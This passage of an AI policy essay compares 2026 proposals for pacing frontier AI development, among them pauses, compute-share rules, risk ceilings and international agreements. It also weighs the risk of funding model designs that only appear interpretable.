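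Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day period hopelessly inadequate. He supposes for the sake of argument that models will reach a dangerous level of ability after six more generations. Waiting 14 days per generation would then add 84 days in total, while waiting 90 days would add almost a year and a half.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects on different grounds that outsiders cannot check the delay. Only Anthropic knows the original date, and it decides which work counts as safety research. The company also released new models in September and November.

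#### Speed or direction?

Anthropic's transfer of staff changes the direction of research inside the company, but the work Anthropic describes, such as reviewing training environments and data, improves the kind of model it already sells. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, among the things Amodei thinks slower development would help with. Like other work that improves the leading branch, interpretability would need continuing support.

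The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts the course of AI, proposes more varied rules in *How to pace the US frontier*, which gives the US government four options.

| Option | Rule | Likely effect on the choice between branches |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Companies stop improving frontier models, for instance by using all their computation to serve customers | Slows opaque scaling, with no support for an alternative |
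| Minimum shares | At least 70% of computation serves outside customers and at least 25% goes to transparent safety research | Slows opaque scaling and pays for research that could include alternatives |
| Older models for research | Companies use AI in their own research only if its training ended at least, say, nine months earlier | Mostly affects speed |
| Risk ceiling | Outside assessors estimate the risk, and companies must stay below a limit such as 1% a month | Rewards a safer design even if it is less efficient |

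Regulators would find it hard to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, so the group would require companies to publish the code and results, with limited exceptions. A company that used this computation to improve its models would then pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. The group would start at about 5% and raise the percentage once the arrangement worked.

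The minimum shares would leave about 5% of computation for capability research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a similar choice for a laboratory that starts with 50% of its computation in capability research, 5% in safety and 45% serving customers. In his scenario, research speed is proportional to the square root of the computation used. Cutting the research share from 50% to 5% would reduce the speed to about 32% of its original level, or to about 45% if safety work contributes as much to capabilities as another 5% of computation would, as the AI Futures Project assumes.

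If that also held for efficiency gains, opaque models whose efficiency had doubled each year would instead improve about 1.36 times a year. An interpretable branch with a multiple of 100 would then catch up in 5.8 years instead of 11.4, if the safety share paid for threefold yearly gains. The rule doesn't require companies to spend that share on alternative designs, and many safety researchers would probably use it to study existing models.

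Publication has mixed effects on tipping because it lets any company adopt an interpretable design that works, but also lets developers of opaque models use whatever part of the research helps them. Li Gan finds that committing to a fixed share before anyone knows how safety research works has little downside, except when safety work also advances capabilities.

In his model, a temporary measure can have a lasting benefit even if the direction of research never changes, because safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the danger at every later stage. He finds it best to spend more on safety early, relative to what customers get. In the scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, diverting spending from customers to safety early on lowers the chance to 51%. He took the 75% from the AI Futures Project's worked example, so these figures are consequences of an assumption,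 not forecasts.

The risk ceiling is the option most likely to change the direction of AI research. The AI Futures Project expects that companies under a ceiling would coordinate on safer algorithms that are ten times less efficient, and would stop letting models reason at length in ways people cannot read. Accepting a tenfold loss of efficiency would be enough to allow the ParityTransformer but not weight-sparse models.

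The group accepts that this option depends on assessors who can judge the risk accurately and resist pressure from companies. It also worries that a ceiling on near-term risk would not reward the many years of research that a design with a large multiple needs.

*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, proposes redirecting research only if automated AI research crosses a danger threshold. The government would then encourage companies to move computation and staff toward spreading existing AI more widely or making automated research safer. This would change the direction of research, but again by shifting effort between activities rather than between ways of building AI.

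### If the limits end or rivals stay out

A pause that ends before the lagging branch has caught up leaves the original incentives in place and may leave the leading branch stronger. The AI Futures Project warns that during a pause companies could prepare large amounts of training data and researchers would keep finding more efficient ways to run existing models. A long international agreement would also keep many chips from being used to build better AI, so progress could be very fast if the agreement collapsed. The group's *AI 2040: Plan A* therefore includes an arrangement called "mutually assured compute destruction".

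The same would apply to a risk ceiling. If the government removed it while the safer design still needed ten times the computation, companies would have a strong incentive to go back to the old one. An interpretable design that needed only twice the computation might stay in use if customers, insurers and regulators had come to depend on it, but this is a hope based on the historical cases.

Rivals outside the agreement limit how long it can last. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by about four to eight months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because Chinese developers rely partly on copying American models and methods. A slowdown by the United States alone would therefore provide about a year at most, enough to close a multiple of about 3 in the best case. The group also thinks that China might slow down voluntarily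 too, and that better security during a slowdown could increase the American lead.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because of foreign competition. The US government could also face pressure from its own companies, as OpenAI's complaint about the cost of its September pause suggests.

An agreement between governments could last much longer. The AI Futures Project's plan would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), and Semafor describes it as cooperation between the United States and China on a temporary pause in frontier research. In theory, that would be enough time even for a weight-sparse design with a multiple of 1,000. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* argues for making all AI research public under such a deal, so that people could learn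 which approaches are dangerous and stop using them. Of the 2026 proposals, this comes closest to choosing between branches, and it would postpone the choice until there is evidence.

No such agreement exists. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Amodei's proposed law would include some of those tools, such as outside evaluators with nearly the same access as employees. Evaluators have had limited access so far, which Mowshowitz attributes to companies wanting to protect their intellectual property.

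### Backing a design that only looks interpretable

In the duration table, a concept-layer design like Steerling-8B might catch up in one to three years, and a weight-sparse model in four to seventeen. A funder that needs results within three years will be tempted to choose the concept-layer design, although people can read only the last step of such a model.

Government purchasing could make the problem worse. If a rule requires only that a system be interpretable, the cheapest design that meets the wording will win the contracts. Its maker will then train staff, write software and help set the tests, all of which will make the next contract easier to win. A company with a more interpretable design would later have to displace that incumbent as well as opaque models. Buyers might also trust the incumbent's system more than an opaque one and monitor it less closely, in which case the intervention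 would have reduced safety.

Gans's model adds a reason for caution about any little-used design, because in the model people learn whether a technology is harmful mainly by using it. Companies have deployed opaque models widely enough to find many of their faults, but nobody has run an interpretable model on that scale. Laboratory research can find some harms beforehand, and Gans notes that this strengthens the case for testing before adoption.

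A funder could ask for evidence that is harder to imitate than readable labels. Gao and colleagues used a circuit to predict a mistake they had not yet seen, and a test could require the same of every candidate design. In another test, one team could hide a fault in a model and a second team could try to find it, once with the interpretable parts and once without. If the parts made no difference, the design would fail however clear its labels were. The funder would have to repeat the tests after further training, because such training made Steerling's concepts less distinct.

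Supporting several designs at once would also reduce the risk, but the delay it causes depends on how fast opaque models are improving. Suppose a funder splits a programme's staff between two designs, and half the staff achieves 71% of the progress, as Donald's estimate for energy research implies. Each design would then improve by a factor of 2.17 a year instead of 3. Closing a 100-fold gap would take 5.9 years instead of 4.2 if opaque models did not improve, and 55 years instead of 11.4 if they improved by a factor of 2 a year. A funder who does not yet know which design to trust can therefore reasonably back two during a real slowdown, but probably not while opaque models improve at their usual speed.
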